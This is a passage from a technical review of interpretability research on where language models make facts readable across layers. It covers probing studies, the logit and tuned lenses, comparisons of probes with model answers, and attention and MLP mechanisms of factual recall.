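| Places in the United States | 29,997 | Coordinates | 0.864 |
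| Places in New York City | 19,838 | Coordinates | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | Year of death | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | Release date | 0.885 |
| News headlines | 28,389 | Publication date | 0.746 |

R² followed a similar pattern across the datasets, rising smoothly through the first half of the layers and then levelling off, at a higher value in larger models. Because the rise is gradual, no particular layer marks the point at which a city's location becomes linearly accessible. Nonlinear probes with 256 neurons did little better than linear ones, reaching an R² of 0.926 for places in the world and only 0.312 for New York.

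Gurnee and Tegmark also varied the words before the name. Adding a question such as "What is the latitude and longitude of" made almost no difference, although the name's tokens could attend to it. A place's location is apparently readable whether or not the prompt asks for it. Adding ten random tokens instead lowered R² by a surprising amount. For headlines, probing a full stop added at the end worked better than probing the last word.

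A probe could achieve a high R² for coordinates even if the hidden state encoded only the country, by learning to output the middle of each country. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore trained probes with whole countries left out. They measured the error for a place as the share of all predictions that landed closer to its true location than its own prediction did, so random guessing would score 0.5. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the error was 0.071 for countries included in training and 0.164 for countries left out. The probes tended to place an unseen country in the right direction from the others but not in the right spot. This suggests that the hidden states encode some geography beyond country membership, but also that country membership accounts for part of the score. The early rise in R² may therefore partly reflect the country becoming readable, and location within a country may not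 follow the same curve across layers.

### Concept Depth

In *Exploring Concept Depth*, Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024) proposed as a general law that more complex concepts become readable in deeper layers. They trained logistic probes on nine models from the Gemma, Llama-2 and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They used nine datasets with yes-or-no labels. Three concern facts (Cities, CommonClaim and Counterfact), four concern emotion or tone in texts such as film reviews and sarcastic headlines, and two require reasoning.

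The first jump and the converging point in the table above are their definitions. With β_i = α_i / α_(i−1), the ratio of one layer's accuracy to the previous layer's, they are:

jumping point = min { i/d : β_i ≥ 1.1 }

converging point = max { i/d : |β_i − 1| < 0.03 }

Jin and colleagues describe the converging point as the place where accuracy levels off or begins to fall, but the formula picks the last layer with a small change. Any curve that is flat at the end therefore converges at the final layer, (d − 1)/d, however early it flattened. Yet Jin and colleagues report early converging points for tasks on which accuracy hardly changes, where the formula would give the final layer. Their figures probably follow a different rule, perhaps the first layer with a small change, which would put the converging point of the invented curve at 0.625 instead of 0.75.

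#### Cities and Counterfact

The main contrast among the factual datasets is between Cities, with statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan", and Counterfact, which Jin and colleagues class as more complex. In Llama-2-13B, the probes had these accuracies:

| | First layer | 25% depth | 50% | 67% | 83% | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.481 | 0.985 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
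| Counterfact | 0.486 | 0.763 | 0.812 | 0.776 | 0.768 | 0.760 |

The accuracy curves for Counterfact and Cities differ most clearly in height. A quarter of the way through the network, accuracy on Counterfact had made 85% of the rise it would make by the halfway point, compared with 98% for Cities. The lag is larger in Gemma-7B, where the figures are 59% and 88%. Accuracy on Counterfact therefore seems to rise somewhat later, but by less than a fixed threshold suggests. Jin and colleagues used a threshold of 0.7 to judge whether a model had grasped a concept, and a lower curve crosses any such threshold later.

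Complexity probably doesn't separate the two datasets either. One false statement from Counterfact, "Kanata South Ward is in Wisconsin", has the same structure as a statement about Tokyo and Japan, but is about a more obscure place.

#### Testing the claim about complexity

Testing the claim that complex concepts appear in deeper layers requires a measure of complexity that doesn't depend on depth. Jin and colleagues had one, since they prompted three models (Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2-7B-Instruct) to answer every item and ranked the datasets by average accuracy. But they also describe a dataset as easy if probes do well on it in early or middle layers, and as complex if probes do well only in deep layers or not at all, which makes the claim true by definition.

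The ranking from prompting allows a fairer test. The datasets, from hardest to easiest, were:

1. Coinflip (0.592)
2. CommonClaim (0.649)
3. Sarcasm (0.660)
4. StrategyQA (0.697)
5. Counterfact (0.713)
6. HateEval (0.764)
7. STSA, a set of film reviews (0.912)
8. Cities (0.920)
9. IMDb (0.938)

Jin and colleagues used the probe curves to class Coinflip, StrategyQA and Counterfact as complex and the other six datasets as easy. Yet two of the easy datasets, CommonClaim and Sarcasm, were harder for the prompted models than two of the complex ones. Ranked from hardest to easiest for the prompted models, the complex datasets are 1st, 4th and 5th of the nine. Three datasets drawn at random would have an equal or lower sum of ranks 13% of the time, so the ranking is weak evidence at best that the complex datasets are harder for prompted models.

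CommonClaim looks easy mainly because a probe can reach high accuracy by guessing the more common label. In Llama-2-7B, the probe at the first layer had an accuracy of 0.740, already above the threshold of 0.7. Its F1 score, which is low if a probe misses most positive examples, was 0.031, so it was evidently giving nearly every statement the common label. Its AUC, which is not inflated by such guessing, was only 0.617. In Gemma-7B, the AUC rose from 0.609 at the first layer to 0.747 halfway through the layers, so information about these claims became more accessible with depth even though accuracy stayed almost flat.

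The choice of summary can even reverse the order of the datasets. Among the six depths tabulated for Gemma-7B, accuracy peaked at 50% or 67% depth on the three complex datasets, but at the last layer on HateEval and IMDb, which are both classed as easy. The evidence supports only part of the proposed law. Some datasets reach a high accuracy within a few layers and others need more, but it isn't clear that complexity is the reason.

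### Why the last layer is a poor default

The vector used to represent a text has often been taken from a language model's last layer. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) compared all layers on 32 tasks that involve sorting, grouping or ranking texts. In nearly every task, an intermediate layer outperformed the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

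"Some intermediate layer is better than the last" is a weak claim on its own, because a 32-layer model has 31 other layers, and one of them will usually score higher by chance if all the layers are about equally good. An improvement of 16% is too large for that explanation, and intermediate layers also do better on larger datasets. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) trained truth probes on Qwen2.5 models of seven sizes. In every model, the best layer was at 64% to 80% of depth. With 100,000 labelled examples, using that layer instead of the last one lowered the probe's error by 0.018 to 0.085.

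Skean and colleagues suspect that the last layers specialise in predicting the next token, at the expense of other information. Results from image models give this some support. A model that learns to predict the next patch of an image was most accurate in its middle layers, as the language models were, while four image models with other training objectives became steadily more accurate up to the last layer.

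How much accuracy falls between mid-depth and the last layer depends on the facts tested. In Llama-2-13B, accuracy at the last layer was 0.003 lower than at mid-depth on Cities and 0.052 lower on Counterfact. A study that tested only well-known capitals might therefore miss the drop.

### What the probe reads at each layer

A profile also depends on how the researcher obtains the vector. Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, tested this with 58 properties of English words, including how common a word is, how concrete it is, and how pleasant people find it. They obtained each word's vector in three ways: from the word alone, from the word in the sentence "What is the meaning of the word …?", and from an average over 50 ordinary sentences that contained it. They used five encoder models like BERT and five decoder models.

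Words on their own produced profiles with marked, late peaks, while words in context produced flatter profiles that stayed at 80% to 90% of the maximum through much of the network. The profiles differed about as much between methods as between models, so a peak found with only one method may come from the method rather than the model.

The choice of score also affected which layers came out best. Tikhomirova and Wulff mainly used a form of selectivity, the R² on real labels minus the R² on shuffled ones. By this measure, the last layer was not the best for any property in any model. In the encoders, 7% of the best layers were in the last fifth of the network by selectivity, compared with 30% by plain R². Part of this gap may come from the subtraction. R² on shuffled labels fell as low as −0.58, because a probe that overfits does worse than guessing the average. Subtracting a negative R² raises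 the selectivity score, especially at the layers where the probe overfits most.

The order of the properties was more stable than their positions. Tikhomirova and Wulff located each property by its centre of mass, measuring from the least selective layer instead of from chance. Frequency came early, concreteness and emotional tone later. With vectors averaged over sentences, the rank correlation was above 0.30 between any two models and above 0.70 for some pairs of the same type. These are properties of words, but for facts about the world it is probably also safer to conclude that A becomes readable before B than that A becomes readable at layer 15.

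Researchers must also choose which vector to probe within each layer. Besides the hidden state it passes on, a layer produces several intermediate vectors, for example after attention or after normalisation, the step that rescales a vector to a standard size. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, trained over 54,000 probes on these vectors in nine language models, using 24 text classification tasks. The best vectors came from about 50% to 70% of the way through the model. The best one was the normalised input to the MLP in eight of the nine models, and in none of them was it the residual stream, which most studies probe.

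Probing the residual stream at 60% depth instead of at the last layer raised accuracy by only about 0.5 percentage points on average. Switching to the normalised vector at the same depth raised it by 2.4 points. This may be because Odonnat and colleagues averaged the vectors of all the tokens in a text, and without normalisation a few very long vectors can dominate the average. If so, normalisation may help less for probes that read a single token, as most probes for facts do.

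The finding makes the two early studies harder to compare. Jin and colleagues took their vectors from this normalisation step, while Gurnee and Tegmark took theirs from the residual stream, so "layer 20" refers to a different point in the computation in each paper.

### Peaks on a plateau

The peak is the most commonly reported summary, but it means very little when the curve is flat. In the invented example, layers 5 and 6 tie at 0.88, so a change of 0.01 in either would determine which layer is the peak.

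The layer where a probe peaks can be arbitrary when several layers score equally well, as happened with the truth probes in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026). In Llama-3.1-8B, the linear probe peaked at layers 13, 15 and 17 on three established benchmarks, but at layer 32, the last layer, on a set of simple statements about topics such as capitals and chemical symbols. Aiersilan notes that several late layers had a perfect AUROC of 1.000 on this set, "making the argmax arbitrary" (the argmax is the layer with the highest score). The peak at layer 32 therefore does not show that the model works out capitals last. Each test set had only about 80 items, so layers whose scores differ slightly may also be effectively tied.

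A range of layers is more informative than a single layer. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, reports all the layers whose accuracy is within one standard deviation of the peak, using the standard deviation of accuracy across cross-validation folds. If that were 0.02 in the invented example, the range would run from layer 4 to layer 6. For one of Kazei's probes, which predicted whether Qwen3-1.7B would answer each of 153 obscure questions correctly, the range covered nearly the whole network. The accuracy curve had a peak although there was probably nothing to locate, since the probe's accuracy there was 2.5 percentage points below that of the best baseline that never saw the hidden states.

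*Character Information in Language Models* (2026) chooses the layer on some folds of the data and measures accuracy on another, to avoid the inflated accuracy that comes from picking the best-scoring layer. Taking the maximum across layers overstated accuracy by 0.001 to 0.019 relative to this method, depending on the task. The correction makes the accuracy estimate less biased but does not make the location of the peak more certain.

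An estimate of the layer at which knowledge appears needs its own estimate of uncertainty. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026), a study of how models work out the results of computer code, records the first layer at which a probe predicts the correct answer for each example. It then resamples the examples many times to estimate how much the typical layer varies. This measure doesn't depend on where the curve peaks, but it is sensitive to lucky guesses. With a true-or-false label, a probe guessing at random would be right about half the time at layer 0, so about half of all facts would seem to be accessible before the model had done any processing. The paper therefore also examines how the probe's confidence in the correct answer changes with depth, which a single lucky guess would affect much less.

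## Readable by a probe versus visible in the model's predictions

The depth profiles so far come from probes, which researchers train on labelled examples. Researchers can also read a hidden state without labels, using the matrix that the model applies to its final hidden state to score every token in the vocabulary. Applying this matrix to the hidden state after any earlier layer approximates what the model would predict if it stopped there. The correct answer often becomes the top prediction much deeper in the network than the layer where a probe works best, and sometimes it never does.

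### The logit lens

The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced this method in 2020 in a blog post, *interpreting GPT*, and called it the logit lens (logits are the scores that the softmax turns into probabilities). For the hidden state h(l) after layer l, it is

LogitLens(h(l)) = softmax(W norm(h(l)))

Here W is the model's own output matrix, and norm is the normalisation just before it. The logit lens in effect zeroes out whatever the later layers would add to the residual stream.

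In GPT-2, the intermediate predictions tended to start as nonsense, then become words of the right part of speech, and by the middle of the network were often close to the final prediction. One exception was a test in which the model correctly repeated the word "plasma" from earlier in the text, but the lens showed "plasma" only in the very last layers. Nostalgebraist warned that the lens reveals only some of the information in a hidden state.

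### Why early layers need a correction

The plain lens works much worse on some other models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) that it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top token was often the input token.

One reason is that the later layers' additions may not average to zero. If they always add roughly the same vector, the model can come to rely on it, and removing it gives W an input unlike any it received in training. The arrangement of the hidden states also drifts from layer to layer, and in some layers a few coordinates with extreme values dominate. An early hidden state may therefore contain a prediction in a form that W cannot decode. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the average prediction of the logit lens differed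 from the model's by 4 to 5 bits, compared with 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model.

Belrose and colleagues' correction, the tuned lens, first applies a learned matrix A and a learned vector b, with a separate pair for each layer:

TunedLens(h(l)) = LogitLens(A_l h(l) + b_l)

They train A and b on ordinary text to bring the lens's prediction as close as possible to the model's own final prediction. The training uses no information about which answers are true. *Darkness Visible* (2026) compared how often each lens predicted the next token correctly in a 12-layer model, over 204,800 tokens:

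| Hidden state | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| Layer 0 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| Layer 3 | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| Layer 6 | 10.8% | 19.0% |
| Layer 9 | 29.5% | 34.9% |
| Layer 11 (last) | 39.0% | 39.0% |

The first row also points to a weakness of the tuned lens. No layer has run yet, so the hidden state identifies little more than the current token. The lens itself has probably learned which tokens tend to follow which, and this may also explain some of its success at later layers. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reports a related criticism, that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the final answer on prompts with unstated intermediate steps. For example, if a question asks for the capital of the country where Mozart was born, the lens might show "Vienna" at a layer where the model has only computed "Austria".

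A newer method, the Jacobian lens, uses the average effect that a small change in a hidden state has on the final hidden states at the same and later positions. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), it describes how a hidden state influences the model's outputs, whereas the two older lenses mainly estimate the next token. The Jacobian lens may not work on every model. In the blog post *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, it did worse than the logit lens at 33 of the 34 layers tested in two GPT-2 models.

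### What a probe can find that a lens cannot

The logit lens scores "Apple" by taking a weighted sum of the numbers in the normalised hidden state, with the row of W for "Apple" as the weights. A linear probe also computes a weighted sum, but it learns its weights from labels, separately at each layer. If the lens reliably ranks the correct object first, a linear readout of the fact exists, so a fact that is visible in the predictions is, for practical purposes, also linearly accessible. The reverse doesn't hold, because the information may lie along a direction that later layers have yet to convert into a score for "Apple".

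What a lens shows also depends on the token position. After "Beats Music", the next word is likely to be "is", so a lens on the hidden state at "Music" is unlikely to rank "Apple" first, even if a probe can predict the owner from that state. A lens also cannot directly show a fact that has no single token, such as a city's coordinates. *PatchLens* (2026) adds that a token that ranks first at layer 10 may be overtaken later, and that the model may use information that never appears as a top-ranked token. *Darkness Visible* gives evidence that correct tokens can lose first place, since the tuned lens ranked the correct token first at some layer for 47% of tokens but still ranked it first at the end for only 39%.

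### Guess, then refine

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) used the tuned lens to follow predictions through GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They gave the models Wikipedia passages cut off at random points and recorded the top-ranked token after every layer.

Early predictions were mostly very common words. In Pythia, the ten most frequent tokens made up more than 75% of the top predictions at the first layer but only about a third of the final ones. By the last layer, the model had replaced about 80% of the first-layer predictions that were among these ten tokens, and nearly all of those outside the thousand most frequent. Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "Guess-then-Refine": without enough context, the model relies on word frequencies, and later layers correct the guess.

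The finding depends heavily on the lens. With the logit lens, rare tokens dominate the predictions from early layers, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to the lens's failure to decode those layers. The tuned lens has the opposite problem, because its training favors common words when the hidden state contains little useful information. Its vector b can store word frequencies independently of the model.

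Gupta and colleagues checked for such a bias in two ways. First, they found that the tuned lens gives common tokens about the same average probability as the model's final output does, but the lens's training objective pushes it towards this result anyway. In a more informative check, they retrained the lens with the weight of "the" cut by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most common early prediction. This suggests that the hidden states do favour "the", although the check covers only one word. The results are good evidence that early layers seldom contain the final prediction in a form that a lens can read, but weaker evidence that the model itself makes guesses there.

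#### The first token of a fact

To test factual recall, Gupta and colleagues used prompts such as "The Statue of Liberty is located in", which the model should continue with "New York City". They kept only correct answers and recorded the earliest layer at which each answer token ranked first. Both models in the table have 32 layers.

| Token the model goes on to produce | Pythia-6.9B | Llama 3 8B |
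|---|---|---|
| Determiner, such as "the" | about 5 | about 5 |
| Answer of a single token | about 15 | about 20 |
| First token of a longer answer | about 25 | about 25 |

Later tokens of an answer appeared at much earlier layers. For three-token answers in Pythia, the averages were about layer 27 for the first token, 20 for the second and 12 for the third. The model has "New York" in its input by the time it predicts "City", so it may only need to complete a familiar phrase. The early appearance of "City" therefore does not show that the model recalled the statue's location by layer 12. The averages also come from different sets of prompts (409 for the first token, 846 for the second and 924 for the third), so some of the difference may be due to the facts tested.

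The gap between single-token and longer answers is harder to interpret. Common names are more likely to be single tokens, so single-token answers may appear earlier because they are more common. The gap also disappeared when Gupta and colleagues looked at incorrect answers, while second and third tokens still tended to appear earlier than first tokens. The difference between first and later tokens is therefore the more robust result. It matters for other lens studies because many score only the first token, which is usually the last part of an answer to become visible.

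#### Early exits and patching

In an early-exit test, Gupta and colleagues stopped at intermediate layers and counted how often the top token matched the final prediction. Later tokens of an answer matched at early layers much more often than first tokens did. This agrees with the main result but doesn't confirm it independently, since they decoded the early exits with the same tuned lens.

Their patching experiment tested multiple-choice questions without using a lens. The lens had suggested that, on these questions, models first collect the permitted answers (A, B, C and D) at the top of the ranking and later choose among them. The researchers copied the hidden state at the answer position from a prompt about a text's sentiment into a multiple-choice question at the same layer. The model still answered with a letter when they copied at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative"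 when they copied at a late one.

The tuned lens predicted the layer of this switch well in three models but not in Llama 3 8B, where the top tokens included "neutral", which was not an option. The experiment supports the two-stage account of multiple choice. It did not test factual recall, so the claim about first tokens still depends on evidence from the lens.

### Mythological knowledge in 18 models

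In *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (August 2026), Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen compared a probe, a lens and the models' answers on the same facts. They took 27 roles from an index of folklore, such as the sun god or the smith of the gods, and listed who fills each role in ten cultures, which gave 270 names. They tested 18 open models with 1.2 to 34 billion parameters.

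For the probe, they put each name into a sentence that did not mention its culture, such as "Perun embodies the role of" followed by a description. They averaged the hidden states over the name and trained a linear classifier to pick one of the ten cultures. For the lens, they gave the model the culture and the role, asked for the name, and checked whether the correct name's first token ranked first. They defined the lens onset as the first layer where this happened for at least 5% of the names.

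The probes' peak accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.88 and averaged 0.79, compared with 0.10 for guessing. The depth of the peak varied among model families, but the lens onset was late in all 18 models, at a relative depth of 0.88 to 0.97. When the models had to write the name, they were right 26% of the time on average. Chelombitko and colleagues conclude that the models represent the cultural distinctions but fail to express them.

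A classifier that saw only fragments of the names' spelling reached 0.60, which makes the probe scores less impressive. In almost every model, the probe already scored at least 0.5 on the embeddings, so the layers added much less than the rise from 0.10 to 0.79 suggests. In one model, Gemma-4-E2B, the probe did not clearly beat the spelling baseline.

The late lens onset is also partly a result of the method. Most models never ranked the correct first token first for even 25% of the names, and a low curve crosses any fixed threshold late. Chelombitko and colleagues used the plain logit lens, which can miss predictions in earlier layers. They expect the probe's peak to come before the lens onset with a tuned lens too, but did not test one. In Qwen-3.6-27B, the lens initially showed "Here" at every layer for every name, because the model was about to begin its reply with "Here is the answer".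 They had to change the prompt to measure an onset.

#### Is the gap between probe and answer fair?

The comparison favours the probe in several ways. The probe trains on labelled examples and chooses from ten cultures, while the model has to produce a name without a list of options. The probe also has to identify the culture from the name "Perun", whereas the model has to recall "Perun" from the culture. Someone who recognises a name as Slavic may well be unable to name the Slavic thunder god.

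Chelombitko and colleagues addressed the difference in format by letting the models choose from the ten names that fill the same role in different cultures. The results for four of the models and the overall average were:

| | Probe | Choosing from ten names | Writing the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| Phi-4 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.31 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.43 |
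| Qwen-3.6-27B | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| Average of 18 models | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.26 |

When the model is given a list to choose from, the average gap between probe and model shrinks from 0.53 to 0.12, and seven of the 18 models do at least as well as the probe. Most of the original gap therefore reflects the difference between choosing an answer and recalling one. For these seven models, there is no evidence that the probe found anything the model could not express.

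Chelombitko and colleagues emphasize the remaining drop, from 0.67 to 0.26, and attribute it to suppression of the correct name during generation. Part of the drop may come from the marking. The accepted answer for the Greek sun god is Apollo, so a model that answers "Helios" is marked wrong, but it can still pick Apollo from a list that doesn't include Helios. This probably explains only a minority of the errors. When a model failed all five wordings of a question, its wrong answers began with the same word only 1.1% of the time, whereas a model with a strong preference for "Helios" would have kept repeating it. But such scattered answers fit a model that cannot recall the name at least as well as they fit one that has found the name and suppressed it.

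A fairer test gives the probe and the model the same candidate answers to judge. *Inside-Out* (2025) did this for three models and four kinds of fact, measuring how often each method scored a correct answer above an incorrect one. The probe beat every method based on the model's outputs in all 12 combinations of model and kind of fact. Its average advantage was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. Some of the gap therefore remains when both judge the same answers, although the probe still benefits from training on labels. The best output-based method asked the model whether a candidate was correct, which is much of the reason Llama's gap was small.

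### "On the Tip of the Tongue"

Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, looked for correct answers inside language models just before the models got a question wrong. They used 500 questions from PopQA and eight Llama, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and later repeated the work on five Qwen3 models. They counted a question as a failure if the first token of the correct answer did not have the highest final score among tokens containing a letter or digit. Each of the eight models failed on 358 to 426 questions.

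They read the hidden state at the last position of the prompt, in layers between 40% and 90% of the model's depth. To count as readable, the correct first token had to score higher than up to eight decoys, which were the first tokens of other answers to the same kind of question. For a question about someone's birthplace, the decoys would be other places. A reader that recognised only the type of answer would therefore gain nothing. Ruscio and Thompson used three readers:

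| Reader | Failures with a readable answer, range over eight models |
|---|---|
| Logit lens | 23–42% |
| A form of tuned lens | 33–43% |
| Probe trained to tell correct tokens from decoys | 27–31% |
| The same probe trained on random labels | 10–15% |
| All three real readers agree | 10–16% |

A reader that picked at random among nine tokens would be right 11% of the time, about as often as the random-label probe. The real readers clearly do better, but some of their advantage may come from favouring common answers, which would beat chance if correct answers are more common on average than the decoys. The random-label probe, like other controls with shuffled labels, would not reveal this.

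#### Changing the final hidden state

The model's choice of first token depends on the margin between two scores:

margin = W_a · h − W_b · h

h is the normalised final hidden state, and W_a and W_b are the rows of W for the correct token and the highest-scoring wrong token. A failure is a question where the margin is negative or zero. Ruscio and Thompson changed h along the direction of W_a until its component in that direction matched the median for questions the model had answered correctly. This put the correct token first in 83% to 92% of failures. A random change of the same size did so in less than 1%, and adjusting only the component along W_b did so in 3% to 8%.

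The edit requires knowing the answer, so it can't be used to correct the model. Its success doesn't show that the model had almost produced the answer, because the edit also worked on failures where no reader had detected it. When Ruscio and Thompson used the logit lens to pair readable and unreadable failures with similar margins, the edit fixed the readable ones less often in all eight models, by 7 to 16 percentage points. A readable answer in the middle layers therefore doesn't indicate that the model was close to giving it.

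With the edit in place, the models produced the correct first token in 83% to 93% of failures but a correct full answer in only 31% to 38%. Some first tokens also begin other names, and the edit does not guide the tokens that follow.

In another experiment, Ruscio and Thompson used pairs of prompts that asked the same question in two formats, only one of which the model answered correctly. They copied the hidden state at the last position from the successful run into the failing one, three quarters of the way through the network. This made the correct token the top prediction in 56% to 89% of cases, compared with 0% to 12% when the copied state came from a different question. There were only 18 to 45 pairs per model, but the differences are large. They show that a model can fail on a fact because of the prompt's format, even though its weights are sufficient to produce the answer.

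#### Why the reading is not a belief

Ruscio and Thompson say their readings do not show what a model believes. Later layers may still alter or cancel what a lens finds in the middle of the network. The two lenses they use, the logit lens and the tuned lens, also differ in which answers they can read. They flag similar shares of the failures, but both flag only 36% to 59% of the questions that either one flags. If readability were belief, a model's beliefs would depend on which lens the researcher chose.

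A lens can give wrong results even at the last layer, where it should reproduce the model's output. An earlier version of the paper normalised the final hidden state twice, because common software returns that state already normalised. With this error, the lens's top token for Qwen2.5-3B matched the model's on only 16% of test questions, compared with 98% after the correction. Ruscio and Thompson withdrew their conclusion that models fall into two groups, one of which the edit could hardly help.

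## Where in the sentence a fact appears, and by what steps

Researchers looking for a fact usually read a model's activations at one of two tokens. Gurnee and Tegmark probed the last token of a name, while Ruscio and Thompson read the last token of the prompt. In "Beats Music is owned by", these are "Music" and "by". At a given layer, the owner may be readable at one token but not the other, so the layer at which a fact appears can depend on which token is read.

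The question comes after "Music", so a probe there shows how early the model gathers general information about the company, while a probe at "by" shows how early the answer to the question appears.

### When information reaches the last token

Only attention moves information between tokens, so blocking it at different layers can show at which layers information moves. Using their roughly 1,200 Counterfact prompts per model, Geva and colleagues blocked the last token's attention either to the subject or to the other words, in 9 neighbouring layers of GPT-2 XL or 5 of GPT-J at a time. They did this by setting the attention scores for those words to −∞ before the softmax, which makes their attention weights zero. They then measured how far the probability of the answer fell.

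Blocking the other words, which express the relation, lowered the probability by at most 35% to 45%. Blocking the subject lowered it by up to 60%, with the largest drops in the network's middle and upper layers. The last token therefore seems to receive information about the relation first and about the subject afterwards. Nearly all the subject information comes from the last token of the subject's name. In GPT-2 XL, the prediction was usually preserved when that token was the only part of the name left unblocked, while blocking it typically lowered the probability by 50% to 100%.

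Some of the damage is unrelated to facts, because GPT-style models do worse whenever the last token cannot attend to the first token of the prompt, whatever that token is, and in many prompts the subject comes first. When the first position was left open, the largest drop for the subject was about 40% instead of 60%, although the two stages remained visible. The layer numbers are also approximate, since each intervention blocked attention across nearly a fifth of the layers. The method blocks only direct attention between positions, so information about Beats Music could still reach "by" through "owned".

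### What gathers at the subject

To find out what the subject's hidden state contains by the time the last token reads it, Geva and colleagues devised a measure called the attributes rate. They computed it as follows:

1. Retrieve 100 Wikipedia paragraphs with the subject's name as the search query, and keep those that contain the exact name in the text or title. This left 54 to 58 per subject on average.
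2. Split the paragraphs into tokens and remove duplicates, common words and tokens of fewer than three characters. About 1,100 tokens remain per subject.
3. Apply the logit lens to the hidden state and take the 50 highest-ranked tokens.
4. Calculate the share of these 50 that occur in the set from step 2.

The rate at the subject's last token rose through the layers to nearly 50%, well above the other positions tested. For the average of the subject's token embeddings, it was only 4.1% in GPT-2 XL and 11.5% in GPT-J, so most of the associations emerge during processing. Geva and colleagues call this subject enrichment.

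The attributes rate measures association, which is weaker than knowledge of a fact. "Apple" counts for Beats Music if any of the paragraphs mentions it, and a rival music service's name would count equally under the same rule. Words such as "music" and "streaming" probably occur in the sets for many subjects. Scoring the same 50 tokens against paragraphs about a different music service would show how much of the 50% is specific to Beats Music rather than to the topic.

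A high rate doesn't imply that the required answer is among the 50 tokens. When attention later moved the answer to the last token, the answer had ranked about 1,000th on average in the lens's output for the subject's state. A few cases where it ranked far lower may inflate that average, but the lens often fails to show the answer at the subject. A linear probe could still find it there.

Early MLPs seem to do most of the enrichment. When Geva and colleagues set the outputs of ten consecutive early MLPs in GPT-2 XL to zero at the last subject token, the attributes rate at layer 40 fell by about 88%. Removing attention outputs instead lowered it by less than 30%. But removing ten MLPs also gives later layers inputs unlike those in training, so some of the loss may be general damage to the model.

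### How the answer gets to the last token

One attribute out of many then has to reach the last token. Geva and colleagues decoded what attention added to the last position at each layer and counted an extraction event when the top-ranked token was the model's answer. Extraction occurred in at least one layer for 68.2% of prompts in GPT-2 XL and 76.7% in GPT-J. For MLP outputs, the figures were 31.3% and 41%. Blocking attention to the subject in GPT-2 XL reduced the 68.2% to 30.2%. Replacing the subject's states with those from early layers, before enrichment, reduced extraction by up to half.

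In some cases, the weights of a single attention head (one of the parallel units in a layer's attention mechanism) link the subject to the answer. For example, one head in GPT-2 XL maps the token "iPod" to "Apple". Geva and colleagues found such a head for 30.2% of extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J.

#### Answers as sums

In this account, the last token uses the question to extract the right attribute from the subject. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) found in *Summing Up The Facts* that much of the selection happens by addition instead. They mainly studied Pythia-2.8B, using hand-written prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of".

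Their method relies on the residual stream being a sum. Apart from normalisation, the final score for "Italy" is the sum of what each attention head and MLP contributes to it. A head's output is itself a weighted sum over the positions it attends to, so its contribution can be split into a part from "Colosseum" and a part from "country of". The following invented numbers show how two incomplete contributions can produce the right answer:

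| Contribution to the score of | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads reading the subject | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Heads reading the relation | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Sum | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Italy stands out only when the outputs of the two rows of heads are added together. Chughtai and colleagues found both subject heads and relation heads, along with mixed heads that do both jobs and MLPs that raise the scores of many possible answers to the relation. Subject heads can promote attributes unrelated to the question. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still raises the score of "basketball". The relation heads promote many countries whatever the subject is, and patching the strongest of them did not lower performance on average.

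These categories are partly a matter of definition, since a head counted as a subject head if at least ten times as much of its contribution to the answer's score came from the subject as from the relation. Preliminary results suggested that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models. The findings are compatible with extraction events, because an event concerns the summed output of all the heads in a layer.

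If an answer is a sum of contributions, a layer-by-layer profile at the last token can be misleading. The layer where a lens first ranks "Apple" at the top may only be where its accumulated score exceeds those of other tokens, with no retrieval of the fact at that layer. An early rise in the score for "Apple" may also come from attention heads that promote well-known companies after any "is owned by".

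*Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall…* (2024) studied models from the GPT-2, OPT and Llama-2 families. It found that some deep MLPs push the last token's state towards the answer, but that the final layer works against correct predictions by mixing in frequent tokens. The answer may therefore be easier to read slightly before the last layer than at it.

### Geometric factual recall

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why a linear probe can read facts from a subject's hidden state. Suppose a model must memorise one answer for each combination of N subjects and R relations. It could give every subject an arbitrary vector and store the facts in the MLP, which would then have to grow in proportion to N × R. Or it could write all of a subject's answers into that subject's vector, so that the MLP only has to select one.

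They prove that the second option works by constructing such a model. Each possible answer gets a code of 6 log₂ N numbers, all +1 or −1. The subject's embedding is a stack of R blocks, where block r contains the code of the answer to relation r. With 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, a code has 72 numbers and the embedding has 16 × 72 + 1 = 1,153. The extra coordinate is for the relation's number, j, which attention combines with the subject's blocks. For every number v in block r, the MLP then computes

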